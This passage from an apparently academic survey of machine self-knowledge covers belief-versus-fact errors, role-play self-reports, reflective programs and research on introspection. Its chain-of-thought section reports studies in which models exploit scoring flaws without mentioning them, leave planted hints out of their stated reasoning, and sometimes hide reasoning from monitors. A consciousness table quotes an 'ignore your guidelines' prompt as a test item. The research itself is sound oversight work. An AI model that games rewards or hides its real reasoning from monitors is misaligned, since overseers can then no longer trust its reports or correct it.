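Language models often get this wrong. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 models on such questions about false beliefs. The models were right 80.7% of the time when the belief was a third person's, but only 54.4% when it was the user's. The journal version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), covers 24 models and 13,000 questions. GPT-4o confirmed 98.2% of the user's true beliefs but 64.4% of the false ones, and DeepSeek R1 fell from over 90% to 14.4%. According to Nature Asia's 2025 press release on the study, when the user held the belief, models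 released since May 2024 were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false one than a true one. When a third person held it, accuracy fell by only 1.6%. The models could evidently separate a belief from the facts, but often failed to do so when the belief was the user's.

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, investigated the cause using ten open models. They replaced "believe" with 17 other expressions and measured how much more often the models confirmed true claims than false ones. The gap was 28 percentage points for "I believe", 50 for "I vaguely remember" and −14 for "I seriously doubt". For false claims, models answered correctly 25.1% of the time when they checked in their written reasoning whether the claim was true, and 75.8% of the time when they did not.

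That comparison alone does not show that fact-checking causes the errors, so Nguyen and Salim also changed the instructions. For "believe" and three similar expressions, accuracy on false claims was 48.3% with no extra instruction. It fell to 37.2% with an instruction to fact-check and rose to 80.7% with an instruction not to. Nguyen and Salim concluded that the models could do the task but confused it with another one.

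In McCarthy's notation, the models make this mistake by answering a question about p in the outer context when the user asked about p in the context of the user's beliefs. When instructed not to check facts, they usually answer in the right context, but about one answer in five is still wrong. Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may make this mistake less often.

### Text that contradicts training

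Geoffrey Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in October 2024. A model whose training text ends before then has no record of the prize, and may have learned that Hinton is not a Nobel laureate. If a user pastes in a news report about the prize, the model should usually accept the report as true. If the user instead pastes in a short story in which Hinton wins the Nobel Prize in Literature, the model should treat that as true only within the story.

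McCarthy and Buvač had a default rule for such cases:

specializes(c1, c2) ∧ ¬ab(p, c1, c2) ∧ ist(c1, p) → ist(c2, p)

If context c1 is a more specialised version of context c2, then any proposition p that is true in c1 is also true in c2, unless p is abnormal (ab) in this respect. A designer could apply this rule to news reports, list unreliable newspapers as exceptions, and not apply it to fiction.

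A language model has to make the same decision about every document in its prompt, using cues such as the date, the style and the user's instructions. This is an advantage over Cyc, whose team had to assign each assertion to a context by hand. But nobody wrote down the model's exceptions, so nobody can read them to find out which forged news reports it will treat as true. The notation also assumes that each claim is a sentence from some source, which is false when researchers add a concept directly to a model's activations.

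### Self-reports in character

Suppose a developer instructs a model to play a nurse called Anna, and it outputs "I have worked in hospitals for twenty years" and then "I can't open the file you sent". The first sentence is true only of Anna, but the second is about the system the user is dealing with, and the user should act on it. Perry's rule does not help separate them, because it requires knowing who the speaker is, and the speaker could be either the character or the network that produces her lines. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly approached the question of who is speaking by treating the usual assistant as one of the many characters a model can compute.

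There is some evidence that networks keep a character's claims apart from what they otherwise represent as true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that when models played historical figures, they answered in character, but their internal representations of which statements are true changed little. This held whether the character came from a prompt, examples or further training. The representations shifted more in models with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. Training meant to give a model a lasting character also began to shift them, most clearly in larger models. A network may therefore have something like an inner and an outer context during role-play, with a boundary that some kinds of training can weaken.

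Reports about consciousness change a great deal with the framing. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, asked OLMo 2, a small open model with about one billion weights, a set of questions 25 times each.

| Prompt | Asserts consciousness | Denies it |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you conscious?" | 2 | 23 |
| The same, in one word and without hedging | 9 | 15 |
| Ignore your guidelines and answer plainly | 19 | 6 |

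When Šekrst asked the model to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human day 24 times, with river walks and birdsong. Removing the hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak changed its self-descriptions more than any rewording did.

Šekrst also traced where the denials came from. The phrase "as an AI language model" was absent from one of the two large text collections used for early training and appeared only 0.28 times per billion tokens in the other. In the sample conversations used for post-training, it appeared about 2,400 to 2,900 times per billion tokens. Šekrst counts a self-report as evidence of what it describes only if "I" refers to the system and the report depends on the state in question. By this standard, the model's denials are no better evidence than its assertions, since training and framing account for both.

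The model was tiny by current standards, but framing affects larger ones too. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) told Gemini, GPT and Claude models to attend to their own cognitive activity. The models then reliably described experiences, but under matched control prompts, including some about consciousness, they almost always denied having any. Šekrst reports that the same research found that suppressing internal features related to deception made claims of experience more frequent. One interpretation is that the denials, rather than the claims, are a performance. Šekrst prefers another, that models draw on human self-descriptions in their training text without representing the result as a performance.

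Even a model's name can come from the prompt. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models tended to favour the name of whichever model they currently identified as.

Contexts make these results easier to interpret. "I am conscious" in one framing and "I am not conscious" in another are compatible as long as each stays in its own context. They contradict each other only under a rule that lifts both out of their contexts and replaces "I" with the same network each time. Anyone who quotes either sentence as evidence about the network has already applied such a rule and should be able to defend it.

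In *The Quine Test*, Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026) in effect tried to lift self-descriptions from one network to another. Ten models described themselves, and other models received these descriptions as instructions. Babu and colleagues then compared the models' choices on 110 questions about preferences, on a scale where 1 means identical choices. Two unrelated models already scored about 0.89, and a model tested twice scored 0.979 against itself.

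On average, the self-descriptions did not bring the other models any closer to the author. The scale could detect a successful transfer, because models given a list of the author's answers scored at least 0.955. When the researchers first assigned the author a set of preferences, its self-description raised the score by 0.185, almost as much as the original instructions did (0.198). A model can thus describe an assigned character well enough for another model to play it. Comparing this with descriptions of the model's usual self isn't quite fair, since an author with assigned preferences could read them in its own prompt. A description may also be accurate but leave out what another model would need to make the same choices.

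### When nobody can read the lifting rules

Pat's formula is useful because a program can hold a second sentence that turns "I" into "Pat", and an engineer can check that sentence. A network has no such sentence for Anna the nurse. Its training may have taught it to treat her career as fiction and the unopened file as fact, but researchers can infer this only from its behaviour and activations. The network also cannot turn all its assumptions into an object like truths(c0). It can write "I have been assuming that the price includes spare parts", which may help, but the network may not mention the assumption that caused the error.

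Cyc's history makes logic look weaker in this comparison, because its builders could manage only trivial lifting. Lenat gives the sentence "Fred told the waiter he wanted some chips", from which people infer that Fred is in a restaurant and wants potato chips, not wood chips. Language models handle such sentences easily. They have largely solved the practical problem for which Cyc needed contexts, but nobody can inspect their solution.

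An evaluator can still write the missing rule herself and test whether a model's reports follow it. "I can't answer this question" should be true or false of the network under its current instructions, whichever character it is playing. She could ask the model for that report as Anna, as a pirate and as the ordinary assistant, and check whether it can answer the question in each role. If the pirate says he can't answer and then answers correctly, his "I" refers to the character, and a user who needs to know what the system can do should ignore the report.

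## Programs that inspect and record their own reasoning

Between the late 1970s and 2015, researchers built several programs that could read parts of their own reasoning, and in some cases change it. These programs implemented a few items on McCarthy's list, including the pedigree of a belief, which is how the program came to hold it. By contrast, when a language model plays Anna the nurse, nobody can read the rule that separates her claims from the network's.

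### Changing a run from inside

A program can contain an accurate description of itself and still be unable to use it. Smith (1984), in *Reflection and Semantics in Lisp*, compared such a description to the words of a drunk who lectures on the evils of drink without realising that they apply to him. Smith wanted the description to have a *causal connection* to the system, so that what happens in the system changes the description, and changing the description changes what the system does.

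His example is a canoeist who capsizes in rapids and swims ashore to work out what went wrong. She needs to know what she was doing when she capsized, and her conclusions must affect how she paddles afterwards. A debugger, which programmers use to examine a running program, has both connections, because it displays the program's state and lets the programmer alter it. A textbook model of how a programming language works has neither, since it doesn't show the state of any running program and editing it doesn't affect one.

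Smith built both connections into 3-Lisp, a version of the programming language Lisp. He had worked out the approach in his MIT thesis, *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages Volume I* (1982). A piece of software called a processor carries out a Lisp program step by step. It keeps track of two things the program normally can't see. The *environment* records the value of each variable, and the *continuation* is whatever remains to be done with the result of the current step.

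In 3-Lisp, a program can call a reflective procedure, which runs one level up, as if it were part of the processor. The procedure receives its arguments (the inputs written in the call), the environment and the continuation as ordinary data. Suppose the program is adding 11 to the result of such a procedure, so that the continuation is "add 11 and return the total". Three of Smith's examples show what the procedure can do:

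- THREE passes the number 3 to the continuation, so the run returns 14.
- QUIT ignores the continuation and returns "QUIT!", so the addition never happens.
- BOUND looks in the environment to see whether a given variable has a value.

BOUND lets a program check whether it has a value before trying to use it, which is a simple form of the self-knowledge that McCarthy's robot needed about Mike's number. In a longer example, x is 1 and the program has started to compute 2 + 3 × 4/(x − 1), which would mean dividing by zero. The program has saved the continuation "add 2", so when it finds that x is 1, it skips the division and multiplication, passes 15 directly to that continuation, and returns 17.

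A reflective procedure is itself a 3-Lisp program, so it has a processor too. Another procedure can inspect that processor from one level higher, and so on without end. Smith argued that a computer can still run this infinite tower because only a finite number of levels contain much information about the particular run.

The information a 3-Lisp program can access about itself depends on the theory its designer chose. Smith chose environments and continuations, so a program can examine those, but it cannot refer to the process doing the computing. He regarded this as a first step towards fuller reflection, in which an agent also reasons about its own situation in the world.

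Some researchers now use reflection as a criterion for self-knowledge in language models, but a model's descriptions of itself are much more loosely connected to what it does than a 3-Lisp program's are. If a model writes "I am now ignoring the price", the sentence becomes part of its input and may influence what follows, but nothing guarantees that it will be true. By contrast, when a 3-Lisp program discards a continuation, the processor has no other instructions to follow.

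### Solving equations by talking about them

FOL, a proof checker that Richard Weyhrauch built at Stanford, could move between a theory and its metatheory. A theory of arithmetic contains sentences about numbers, and its metatheory contains sentences about those sentences. Weyhrauch's 1978 report *Prolegomena* illustrates the difference with the equation n + 2 = 7.

Within arithmetic, FOL can subtract 2 from both sides, simplify and arrive at n = 5, using general theorems about numbers. It would have to do this again for every new equation. In the metatheory, the equation is a string of symbols, and a user can tell FOL how to handle all strings of that kind:

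1. A solvable equation has a variable plus or minus a numeral on the left and a numeral on the right. If the sign is plus, the numeral on the right must be the larger one, because the theory covers only natural numbers.
2. To solve the equation, subtract the left numeral from the right one if the sign is plus, and add them if it is minus.
3. If an equation fits the definition, then "the variable equals the result" is a theorem of arithmetic.

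The user then types a command to reflect and names the equation. FOL switches to the metatheory, checks the equation against the definition and computes 5. It then returns to arithmetic and adds the line n = 5, so a calculation in the metatheory has replaced a proof in the theory. Weyhrauch considered it reasonable to say that FOL had learned to solve such equations, and it had done so by being told, which is how McCarthy hoped people would improve the advice taker.

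To return to arithmetic, FOL uses a *reflection principle*, a rule that lets it assert a sentence once the metatheory has classified that sentence as a theorem. If the user's recipe is wrong, FOL will assert wrong answers. Weyhrauch thought that "the teacher told me" could be a reasonable justification, but pointed out that a user could instead tell FOL to construct the ordinary proof. The critical survey *Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving* questions whether theorem provers need reflection principles in practice.

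Weyhrauch also gave META, FOL's general metatheory, a name for itself so that it could reason about its own contents. This worked in a simple case but caused an unexpected problem. If someone asks META twice in a row for the highest step number in its proof, it gives two different answers, because giving the first answer adds to the proof. The answers seem to contradict each other unless each includes the time at which it was true. McCarthy's formulas avoid this by including the situation s in which the machine knows something.

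### A reason attached to every belief

Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system, published in 1979, keeps track of why a program believes what it does. It works alongside a problem solver, which draws the conclusions. For each conclusion, the problem solver supplies a justification, consisting of a list of sentences that the program must believe and a list of sentences that it must *not* believe. Here is an example with three beliefs:

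| Belief | Must believe | Must not believe |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It is Sunday | (premise) | |
| 2. The office is closed | 1 | "There is a deadline on Monday" |
| 3. Mike is at home | 2 | |

The system labels each sentence IN if the program believes it and OUT if it does not. A sentence is IN if, for at least one of its justifications, every sentence in the first list is IN and every sentence in the second is OUT. The program has no information about a deadline, so the deadline sentence is OUT and all three beliefs are IN.

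If someone asks why the program believes that Mike is at home, the system follows the table upwards. The program believes he is at home because it believes the office is closed, and it believes the office is closed because it is Sunday and it does not believe there is a deadline. If the program then learns that there is a deadline, belief 2 loses its only justification and goes OUT, so belief 3 goes OUT as well, while belief 1 stays IN. If the problem solver had also recorded that Mike's car is outside his house as a second justification for belief 3, that belief would stay IN, and the system would now give the car as the reason.

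The second list lets the program use its own ignorance as a reason for a belief, as Moore's logic did. The system can also partly answer McCarthy's harder question, "Why don't I believe p?" It keeps the old justification for "Mike is at home" even when the sentence is OUT, so it can identify the condition that failed. It cannot answer the question for a sentence that never had a justification.

When two beliefs contradict each other, the system traces both back to their assumptions and withdraws one of the assumptions. It also requires the support for every belief to be non-circular, so the belief that a bridge is safe can't stay IN by supporting itself. But the system doesn't check whether a justification is any good, so if the problem solver infers Mike's whereabouts from his horoscope, the system will maintain that belief like any other.

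### Noticing that something has gone wrong

In an early desert race for driverless vehicles, one entry reached a fence that its sensors could not detect and kept trying to drive through it. Anderson and Perlis argued in *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement* (2005) that the vehicle could have recovered without better sensors if it had expected to move forward and noticed that it wasn't moving. It could then have tried something else or asked for help.

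The proposed *metacognitive loop* has three steps: note an anomaly, assess it, and guide a response into place. *A Review of Recent Research in Metareasoning and Metalearning* (Anderson and Oates, 2007) defines the general arrangement as two components, in which the second receives information about the state of the first and exerts control over it. These two flows are the two directions of Smith's causal connection.

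Anderson and Perlis's programs run on *active logic*, in which every inference takes one step of time and the knowledge base always includes the current step number. If P and ¬P are both in the knowledge base at step i, the program adds Contra(i, P, ¬P) at the next step. The program can then reason about the contradiction like any other fact, whereas in a truth maintenance system a separate process resolves it. The contradiction doesn't lead to belief in everything, because the program's beliefs depend only on the inferences it has drawn so far.

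One example concerns a person waiting for a friend at a restaurant:

1. At 12:00, the program expects to see the friend but doesn't see him.
2. By 12:02, it has turned the expectation into the assertion "I see him", which now stands next to "I do not see him".
3. At 12:03, it records the contradiction and looks it up in a list of known kinds of anomaly. It finds "missed appointment", for which the first remedy is to phone.

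The method improved a program that controlled trains through typed conversation. When a user typed "Send the Boston train to New York", the program sent one of the trains in Boston. If the user then typed "No, send the Boston train to New York", the original program sent the same train again. The improved one detected an apparent conflict between the two commands, inferred that it had picked the wrong train and sent another. When a user typed "Send the Metro to Boston", a later version, ALFRED, reported that "Metro" wasn't in its vocabulary and requested a definition. ALFRED's response matches McCarthy's 1979 example of machine introspection.

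In *The metacognitive loop I*, Anderson, Oates and colleagues (2006) measured the benefit in a simpler setting. A program moved around a grid of 64 squares with a reward in each of two opposite corners, and learned by trial and error which way to go from each square. After 10,000 moves, they changed the rewards, and they tested 22 different changes 20 times each. In the worst case, a reward of 10 and a penalty of 10 swapped places, and the program kept avoiding the corner that had become valuable.

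A version that started learning from scratch whenever its expectations had failed three times recovered better from large changes, but after small changes, starting over can do more harm than good. A more sophisticated version chose between doing nothing, making a small adjustment and relearning everything. It did best overall, though not after medium-sized changes.

Anderson and colleagues concluded that monitoring is worthwhile when D × V > F × I, ignoring the overhead of the monitoring itself. D is the number of real problems it detects, V the average gain from fixing one, F the number of false alarms and I the average loss from each. For example, fixing five real problems for a gain of 10 points each does not make up for 20 false alarms that lose 3 points each. The loop also misses opportunities that don't affect performance, such as a new reward in a region the program has learned to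 avoid.

Schubert considered self-monitoring weaker than explicit self-awareness, since operating systems and thermostats do it too. The learner on the grid compares its average reward with the reward it expected, but has no general ability to reason about itself. ALFRED comes closer to explicit self-awareness because it can conclude that it knows a word's spelling but not its meaning, and use that conclusion to decide what to ask.

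By then a field had begun to form around such work. DARPA, the research agency of the US military, held a workshop on self-aware computer systems in Washington in April 2004. Amir, Anderson and Chaudhri (2007) wrote in *Report on DARPA workshop on self aware computer systems* that researchers were only beginning to understand what self-awareness meant and what a self-aware system could do that others could not. In slides from that August, McCarthy asked when keeping a trace or a journal involves self-awareness. Judging from Doyle's system, it may do so when the program itself uses the trace to revise its beliefs, but not when only a programmer reads it.

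In March 2005, the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a symposium called "Metacognition in Computation" in Palo Alto as part of its spring series. Schubert presented his requirements there, and the proceedings also contain a history of the subject and work towards a formal theory of everyday psychology.

### Three robots and two kinds of pill

In 2015 Bringsjord, Licato and colleagues, in *Real Robots that Pass Human Tests of Self-Consciousness*, had three small humanoid robots take a test that the philosopher Luciano Floridi had adapted from the wise-men puzzle. In Floridi's version, each robot swallows a pill that is either harmless or makes it unable to speak, and must then say which it received and prove it. The demonstration went as follows:

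1. A tester tapped each robot on the head in place of giving it a pill. Two of the robots had their speech switched off, but none of the three knew which.
2. The tester asked, "Which pill did you receive?"
3. Each robot tried to prove that it had not taken the silencing pill. None could, so each tried to say "I don't know".
4. Only one robot made a sound. It heard itself, added this fact to its knowledge base and tried the proof again.
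5. The proof now succeeded, and the robot announced that it had not received the silencing pill.

A robot that takes the silencing pill can't speak afterwards, and this robot has spoken, so it did not take that pill. Its statement "I don't know" was true, but making it gave the robot the evidence it had lacked.

The researchers supplied a good deal by hand. They gave the robots the rule about the pill and the fact that each robot had received one pill or the other, and they chose a form of inference that made this proof easier. In a simulated version of the test, they did not model hearing. After the robot displayed "I don't know", they inserted the sentence "I myself said 'I don't know'" into its knowledge base, and the tester had to ask the question again.

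The most interesting step is the robot's recognition of its own voice, because the proof required it to know that it had spoken, not just that somebody had, but the simulation skipped this step. The demonstration shows that a program can reason correctly from a sentence about itself, but it is weak evidence that the program can obtain such a sentence unaided. The robot also learned about itself by listening, and a bystander who knew the rules and saw which robot spoke could have reached the same conclusion. Bringsjord did not think that the robots were self-conscious. He held that no machine can be conscious in the full sense, and that the project reproduced only the logical structure of self-consciousness.

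### Whether written reasoning names the real causes

Before they answer, many language models write out their reasoning in a text called a chain of thought. It looks like the record that Doyle's system kept, and it is much easier to read. Researchers call it *faithful* if it reflects what determined the answer.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether models' explanations mention a known influence on their answers. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. This made the models more likely to choose A on the next question, even when it was wrong. Of 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, only one mentioned the pattern.

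Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as an answer hidden in the file's metadata or a remark that a professor favoured a certain option. They then examined the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, since the hint had probably caused the switch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Reasoning texts that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

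Chen and colleagues also trained models in six artificial settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded a wrong answer. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. Rewarding correct answers on hard problems made the reasoning more faithful at first, but faithfulness levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

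Models can also give unfaithful reasons when nobody has planted a hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" Some models systematically answered "yes" to both or "no" to both, with a plausible argument each time. This happened with 13% of the pairs for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. The same Claude model left most of the planted hints out of its stated reasoning, so a model whose arguments rarely conflict may still omit what influenced it.

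Using a hint takes little work, so a model can do it without writing anything down. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied harder tasks, in which a model had to work through several steps to do something it should not. The written reasoning usually revealed what the model was doing, and models could hide it only with considerable help, such as detailed instructions from people. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI similarly found that most of the leading models they tested could be monitored fairly well, though not perfectly, through their reasoning, and that longer reasoning generally made monitoring easier.

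These results are compatible because a model that needs its written reasoning as working memory has to include the important steps, but can leave out an influence that its activations handle alone. An overseer should therefore trust the written reasoning more for long calculations and plans than for a preference that a single remark in the prompt could produce.

### Adding 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the Anthropic study that traced the default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku, also traced how the model adds 36 and 59. It found two paths that operate at the same time. One estimates the total, and the other works out from the 6 and the 9 that the last digit is 5. Together they produce 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

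The researchers suggested that the model learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations, but had to find its own way to add. Its description is therefore probably a confabulation, and the model gave it only after answering. If the model instead writes out the carrying before it answers, it can read the carried 1 from its own text, and the description becomes part of the calculation. Even then, the text won't show how the model worked out that 6 + 9 is 15.

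Steps written before the answer can also misrepresent how the model reached it. In another test, Haiku had to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5 and round the result down. It could not compute the cosine, and the user had suggested that the answer was 4. Haiku worked backwards from 4 and wrote that the cosine was about 0.8. The researchers could see in the model's activations that the suggested answer influenced this step, but the written solution looked like an ordinary calculation.

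### Why one record is faithful and the other may not be

In Doyle's system, the justifications determine which beliefs are IN. If an engineer deletes the justification for "The office is closed", that belief goes OUT, and so does "Mike is at home", which depends on it. The record of why the system holds a belief is faithful by construction, because a reason that is not recorded has no effect on whether the belief is IN or OUT.

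A language model computes its answer from activations, which its written reasoning only partly determines. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut the reasoning short or inserted a mistake, then checked whether the answer changed. It usually changed on some tasks but rarely on others. On most tasks, larger models depended less on the written reasoning. If someone deletes "the office is closed" from a model's reasoning, the model may still answer that Mike is at home, because it can draw on the question and its weights.

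Training alone doesn't ensure that a language model's explanation of its reasoning is accurate. Ordinary next-token training rewards text that resembles human explanations, and later training often rewards a correct final answer. A text can meet both criteria without describing what the network did.

Doyle's guarantee covers only the steps from one recorded belief to another, not why the problem solver looked for those steps or where the premises came from. If a neural network identifies Mike's car in a photograph and passes "Mike's car is outside" to the system as a premise, the record of reasons stops at that premise. Most of what language models are good at, such as recognising an object or judging which facts are relevant, would go unrecorded.

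Developers can still get a faithful record of some of what a model does by moving steps out of the network. If a model writes a proof and a proof checker accepts it, the proof shows why the conclusion follows, even if the model reached the conclusion another way. Similarly, if software logs an agent's actions, the log shows which files the agent opened and which commands it ran, whatever the model writes about them. Neither record shows why the model chose that proof or opened that file.

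## Whether a model knows itself better than an observer does

When an agent opens a file, the model behind it can offer a reason, but so can anyone who reads the agent's log. The model's reason deserves more trust only if the model has *privileged access*, meaning information about its own states that an observer who sees the same inputs and outputs lacks.

McCarthy's programs could know themselves by observing sentences in their memory, but this access wasn't privileged, because an engineer could read the same sentences. Bryson (2009) noted that ordinary software is just as open to anyone with a debugger. McCarthy doubted that self-observation needs a special mechanism.

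A language model has no instruction for reading its own weights. Each layer multiplies activations by weights, but no step produces a description of those weights for a later step to use. The network can find out whether its weights encode Mike's number only by trying to compute it. The network has better access to its activations, but its reports about them need not depend on them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) contrasts such networks with early expert systems such as MYCIN, a medical program built from explicit rules. Such a system can explain a decision by showing the rule it executed.

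For language models, privileged access is useful mainly as a test of whether a model's self-description comes from introspection. If an outsider can describe the model as accurately as it describes itself, its accuracy is not evidence of introspection.

### Three routes to a right answer

The result of such a test depends on what the outsider may use. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) allows only the model's input and output text. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) allows a second, stronger model that has the first model's training data. Siyuan Song, Harvey Lederman and colleagues proposed a stricter standard in 2025, under which a model must be more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

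Suppose someone asks a model what the second letter of its output would be if it had to complete "Near the summits of Mount". The model would in fact write "Fuji", so the right answer is "u". It could arrive at this answer by three routes:

- **General knowledge.** The model has learned which mountains people and language models tend to mention, and it guesses.
- **Self-simulation.** The network begins to compute the completion as if it had to write it, arrives at "Fuji" internally and extracts the second letter.
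- **Reading a state.** One part of the network represents the state of another part, for instance that "Fuji" is the leading candidate, and the answer depends on that representation.

An outsider can have the same general knowledge as the model, but a different network that simulates the completion may produce "Everest" instead of the model's answer. A model that predicts its own response better than a well-informed outsider does has therefore probably done more than guess, but it may have either simulated the response or read an internal state.

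Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that this difference matters. For introspection in the strong sense, they require both privileged access and a second-order representation, which is an internal state that represents another internal state of the same system. When a model classifies a film review as positive, it uses activations that encode the review's sentiment, but nobody concludes that it is introspecting on those activations. Singh and colleagues compare their requirement to reflection in programming languages such as 3-Lisp. Self-simulation fails their test, though it can pass a weaker one that requires only an accurate report with an internal cause.

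### Predicting one's own output

Binder and colleagues fine-tuned one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model to predict the behaviour of the first. They asked about a property of the answer, such as its second character, whether it would be even or whether it would favour gaining wealth, because a model asked for the answer itself could ignore the word "suppose" in the question and just answer. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning. Each was trained on about 30,000 examples, with the same number and mix for both, and tested on kinds of task absent from the training.

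| | Llama 3.1 70B predicts | GPT-4o predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama's behaviour | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o's behaviour | 36.6% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More data did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5, an older model, had an advantage of less than one percentage point in predicting itself.

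Two further results suggest that the models had done more than memorise a description of themselves. The training examples contained only each model's most likely answer, but the trained models also predicted how their answers would vary. For example, a model that answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10% should predict a 70% probability that the second letter of its answer will be "a". On a task of this kind, Llama's average error fell from 23.0 to 8.7 after it trained on its own behaviour, but only to 21.3 after it trained on another model's.

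Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training data included no questions about GPT-4o itself. Where its behaviour had changed, GPT-4o's predictions of its own answers matched the new answers 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7%.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, which fits the results well because a simulated answer changes when the real one does. Simulation would also explain why the models failed to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the main character of a story or the length of a response. A network may be able to compute one word internally before it answers, but not a whole story. Llama correctly predicted whether it would change its answer after a prompt such as "Are you sure?" 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o correctly predicted this about Llama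 76.5% of the time, so general knowledge of how models behave was apparently enough for this task.

The ability that Binder and colleagues found is narrow. Before fine-tuning, the models scored about the same as a baseline that always gives the most common answer to each type of question. Fine-tuning also didn't consistently improve their results on most other tests of self-knowledge. An observer can also find the second letter of a model's answer by running the model.

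### Comparing a model with its near twins

A model may also predict itself best for another reason. Someone who assumes that everybody shares her taste in food will predict her own orders better than anyone else's, without any special insight into herself. Similarly, a model that always predicts the response most natural to it will match its own behaviour best, because no other model is exactly like it.

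Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, designed a test that controls for similarity. They used 21 open models with between 1.5 and 405 billion weights, including OLMo models that differed only in the random seed used in training. For pairs of sentences that differed in one grammatical feature, they measured two things:

1. how much more probable the model's own calculations made one sentence than the other
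2. how strongly the model preferred that sentence when asked, for example, which was better English

Song and colleagues then compared every model's stated preferences with every model's probabilities. If a model can introspect on its probabilities, its stated preferences should match them better than they match a very similar model's probabilities. They found no such advantage. On the 294 pairs where the models disagreed enough to be informative, the average correlation between stated preferences and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even when both came from the same model.

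In a second experiment, models judged which of two words better continued a text. A model's own probabilities still had no advantage, although one might expect better self-knowledge on this task because language models are trained to predict the next word. The texts came from Wikipedia and recent news, or were grammatical nonsense or random strings of words. The last two kinds had no correct continuation, so models could not agree on them merely by all being right.

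But these prompts asked about English, not about the model. Asking which sentence is better doesn't call for a model to report its own probabilities, even if it can. The experiments are therefore good evidence against using such questions to measure what a model has learned about grammar, but weaker evidence that it cannot report its probabilities. They also don't contradict the results of Binder and colleagues, whose models predicted their own behavior well only after being trained to do so.

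Similar doubts apply to reports about a model's sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the system picks each token. Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan reported in 2025 that a model could correctly identify its temperature after writing a sentence. As Aoki and colleagues describe it, Song, Lederman and colleagues found that the model was judging by style. It generally reported a high temperature after a request for a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a request for a "factual" sentence, whatever the setting was. Another model that read the same text inferred the temperature just as well. This is the clearest case of a model using general knowledge to produce a report that appears introspective. The system applies the temperature after the network has computed its probabilities, so the network cannot read the setting directly. At best, it could detect afterwards that the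 chosen tokens were ones to which it had assigned low probabilities.

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, did find an advantage without training models to predict themselves. Their Introspect-Bench has 796 items in four tasks, which they gave to about ten models:

- predict one of the first ten words of your response
- predict which side of an ethical dilemma you would take after reasoning about it
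- work out which of five similar questions produced a given response of yours
- give clues to a secret word so that a fresh copy of you can guess it

On average, models did better on tasks about their own behaviour than other models did. If there were no real difference, a gap this large would occur about 2% of the time. But the other models were unrelated rather than near twins, so similarity alone might explain the gap. The clue task is especially open to this objection, because two copies that associate the same words will understand each other's clues without any self-knowledge. Every model also scored above 90% on that task, which left little room for differences.

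For the dilemmas, Naphade and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to predict, without written reasoning, what it would choose after reasoning. Its predictions were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers were. The researchers looked for the cause in a smaller model, Qwen3-32B. When it predicted its own choice, one layer spread its attention more widely over the text of the dilemma. Copying this pattern into the run that gave the immediate answer accounted for 23.9% of the difference between the two. The researchers conjecture that the wider attention leads to a more careful analysis. If so, asking for a prediction prompted that analysis, which is closer to simulating the reasoning than to reading an internal state.

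### Preferences that the training data never stated

In 2025, Dillon Plunkett and colleagues tested whether models can report why they choose as they do. Singh and colleagues call the study the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind. A model asked how it weighs price against size can repeat what people usually say. To avoid this, Plunkett and colleagues invented 100 people, each choosing among things such as flats or refrigerators with five numerical features. They drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each feature and fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 choices that followed from the weights, without including the weights in the training data.

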